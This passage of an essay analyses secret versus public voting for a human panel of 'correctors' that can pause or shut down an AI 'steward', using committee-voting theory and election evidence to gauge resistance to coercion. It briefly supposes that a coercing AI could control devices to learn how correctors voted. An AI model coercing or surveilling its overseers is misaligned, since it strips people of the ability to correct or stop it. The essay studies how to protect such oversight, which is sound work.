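Her conclusion depends on how predictable she thinks she is. Suppose she starts 10 percent sure that he can see her ballot. If she believes a guesser would be right only half the time, three correct messages should make her 47 percent sure, and the threat he needs falls from $400,000 to $85,000. If she knows a guesser would be right nine times in ten, the same messages should make her only 13 percent sure, and he still has to threaten about $300,000. Telling correctors how predictable they are could therefore protect them.

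Practice votes would help too. Each corrector could toss a coin in private and let the result decide their vote on a motion with no consequences. Someone who could see the ballots could name these votes, but even a very capable AI that was guessing would be right only half the time. A coercer could refuse to name the practice votes, but correctors would have good reason to ask why. Practice would also give new correctors some of the experience that American first-time voters lack.

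### Two theories of open and secret committees

Economists who study committees usually assume that outsiders influence members through their careers or through rewards. The economists' conclusions about secrecy depend on which of these the members care about.

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, assumes that each member wants a good reputation. Outsiders judge each member by her own vote if voting is public, but if it is secret they see only the committee's decision and judge every member by that. Levy finds that members who vote in secret go along with existing biases. For example, if the rules require a large majority for a reform, members vote against reforms more often in secret than in public, which makes a secret committee less likely to accept one.

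If secrecy made each corrector less likely to approve a pause, the panel's chance of approving it could fall even more. Suppose a pause needs four approvals out of five, and each corrector would independently approve with probability 0.8 in an open vote. The pause would pass 74 percent of the time. If secrecy lowered that probability to 0.7, the pause would pass only 53 percent of the time. These probabilities are invented, and the actual size of the effect would depend on the panel.

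That is a reason for open voting where a panel must use a high threshold, perhaps because the states that share control of the steward insist on one. But Levy also finds that with the right voting rule, a committee that votes in secret can make better decisions than one that votes openly. A bare majority rule would at least not add a bias, though correctors might still lean towards leaving the steward alone because it has worked well so far.

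*A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees* (Seidmann, 2009) models committee members who care about both the decision itself and the rewards outsiders will give them for representing their interests. If there are only two options, a committee that votes in private serves the organization's goals better than one that votes in public, and better than a single member chosen at random. With more than two options, private voting still does better if the outsiders are in equivalent positions.

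A vote on whether to pause the steward has two options, so Seidmann's result favours secrecy. The result would apply to a panel choosing between a pause, a shutdown and dissolution only if no outsider had an advantage over the others. Outsiders in equivalent positions benefit most when the committee votes in public. If states appoint the correctors, a state that demands to see how its own corrector voted may therefore benefit while the decision gets worse.

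The two theories do not directly contradict each other, because a corrector could care about both her reputation and her rewards. Whether a public or secret vote is better depends on which pressure is stronger. A panel worried mainly about timid experts has some reason to vote in public, while one worried about people who pay or punish its members has a reason to vote in secret.

Tests of such theories use much milder pressure than a coercer would. In a 2006 version of the same paper, Seidmann tested the model on the votes of monetary policy committees, which set interest rates. Like a panel, these committees are small groups of experts, but their members mostly worry about reputations and future appointments. Laboratory evidence suggests that when committee members want to look competent, public voting reduces the biases of competent members and secret voting reduces those of incompetent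 ones. Overall, public voting leads to better decisions when the bias is large, and secret voting does when it is small. If correctors had a strong bias towards leaving the steward alone and nobody was threatening them, this would be an argument for publishing their votes.

### The case for making correctors vote in public

In a companion article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, Levy summarizes the wider debate. Supporters of openness expect it to make members more accountable and decisions more predictable, and to let the public benefit from expert information. Critics reply that people who vote in public hide their private views and follow popular sentiment, so the committee loses the information it was supposed to combine.

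Correctors who vote in secret might not study the evidence. On a panel of nine that decides by majority, if the other eight members each approve with probability 0.9, one corrector's vote decides the outcome only about once in 200 times. She has little selfish reason to spend a week studying the evidence, and nobody can tell from a secret ballot whether she did. Publishing her vote would not reveal this either, because she could copy a respected colleague. A panel could instead publish who attended the briefings, or require each corrector to pass a test on the evidence before she votes.

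Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a corrector who sells her vote. Tracing keys are meant to solve this problem for signed approvals, but they risk exposing honest approvers. However, votes are easier to sell when they are public, and the cheapest bribes, which go only to decisive voters, depend on public votes.

The most serious objection to secret ballots is that no corrector can be held responsible for her vote. If the panel refuses to pause a steward that then causes a disaster, each corrector can claim that she voted to pause it. The public could replace the whole panel, but that would also punish the correctors who were right. Requiring the panel to publish joint reasons for each decision would let outsiders judge its reasoning, though a corrector who disagreed could not safely say so.

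The usual argument against public voting is that it makes a corrector accountable to everyone who can see her vote, including a coercer. If he can hurt her more than the public can, she will vote as he wants. How strong this argument is depends on how serious his threats are and on what the panel publishes.

Suppose the public would remove a corrector for wrongly refusing a pause, which would cost her $300,000, and would recognize the mistake half the time. An open vote then gives her $150,000 worth of reasons to approve, besides the $40,000 she loses by voting against her judgement. A coercer has to threaten more than $190,000 to make her refuse. In a secret vote he has to threaten more than $40,000 divided by the privacy level δ. For a panel of five that needs three approvals, leaving aside her stake in the outcome, the smallest effective threats are:

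| What the panel publishes | Colleagues each approve with probability 0.9 | Colleagues are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| The count | $61,000 | $107,000 |
| Only the outcome | $823,000 | $107,000 |

On these figures, a small panel that votes in secret but publishes its count protects its members less than open voting does. If the count is hidden too, the secret ballot protects them more, but only when the outcome is predictable. Open voting would protect members less if the public could not see the evidence, which is likely in an emergency involving state secrets, and less still if the public sided with the coercer.

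A state's threat to a corrector's life would exceed every figure in the table. Larger penalties from the public could not realistically match such a threat, but a larger panel that published only the outcome could, at least when the evidence was clear. With 25 correctors, 13 approvals needed and colleagues who each approve with probability 0.9, δ is less than one in a million, which raises the smallest effective threat above $40 billion.

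Publishing each vote after, say, ten years would let both historians and patient coercers judge the correctors. A delay works best against coercers who will have lost power by then, but a state or an AI may still hold power.

### From elections and ordinary committees to a small panel

A Chilean farm worker's vote was hidden among far more votes than a corrector's would be on a panel of five. In the 1958 presidential election, 1,235,552 people voted, or roughly 4,200 per municipality. If a landlord saw only the municipal result and opinion was evenly split, δ for one worker's vote was about 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a panel of five that publishes its count. Landlords could also do less to their workers than a hostile state could do to a corrector. A landlord who expelled everyone on the estate would have had nobody to bring in the harvest, whereas a coercer who punished all five correctors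 might lose nothing.

The Chilean result therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people who depend on a powerful person for their living will vote differently once he can no longer see their ballots. The American experiments also show that some people need convincing that their ballots are secret, but the worries about privacy in those experiments were mild, and most people who received reassurance still did not vote. We can't infer from either body of evidence how many correctors would trust a well-designed ballot while someone was threatening their families.

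Applying the committee models to threats is also an inference. Avoiding a punishment can replace a reward in the calculations, but the models assume that outsiders learn only what the committee publishes. A state that bugged the room, or an AI that controlled the devices, might learn more.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with an experiment. Volunteers would vote in panels of five, with money at stake for a correct decision, while a bluffing coercer threatened to fine anyone who approved. Some panels would first see a demonstration of how the ballot works, and some would first hold practice votes. Researchers could then compare the panels to measure how much each kind of preparation reduces obedience to a bluff, although no ethical experiment could make the threat as frightening as a real one.
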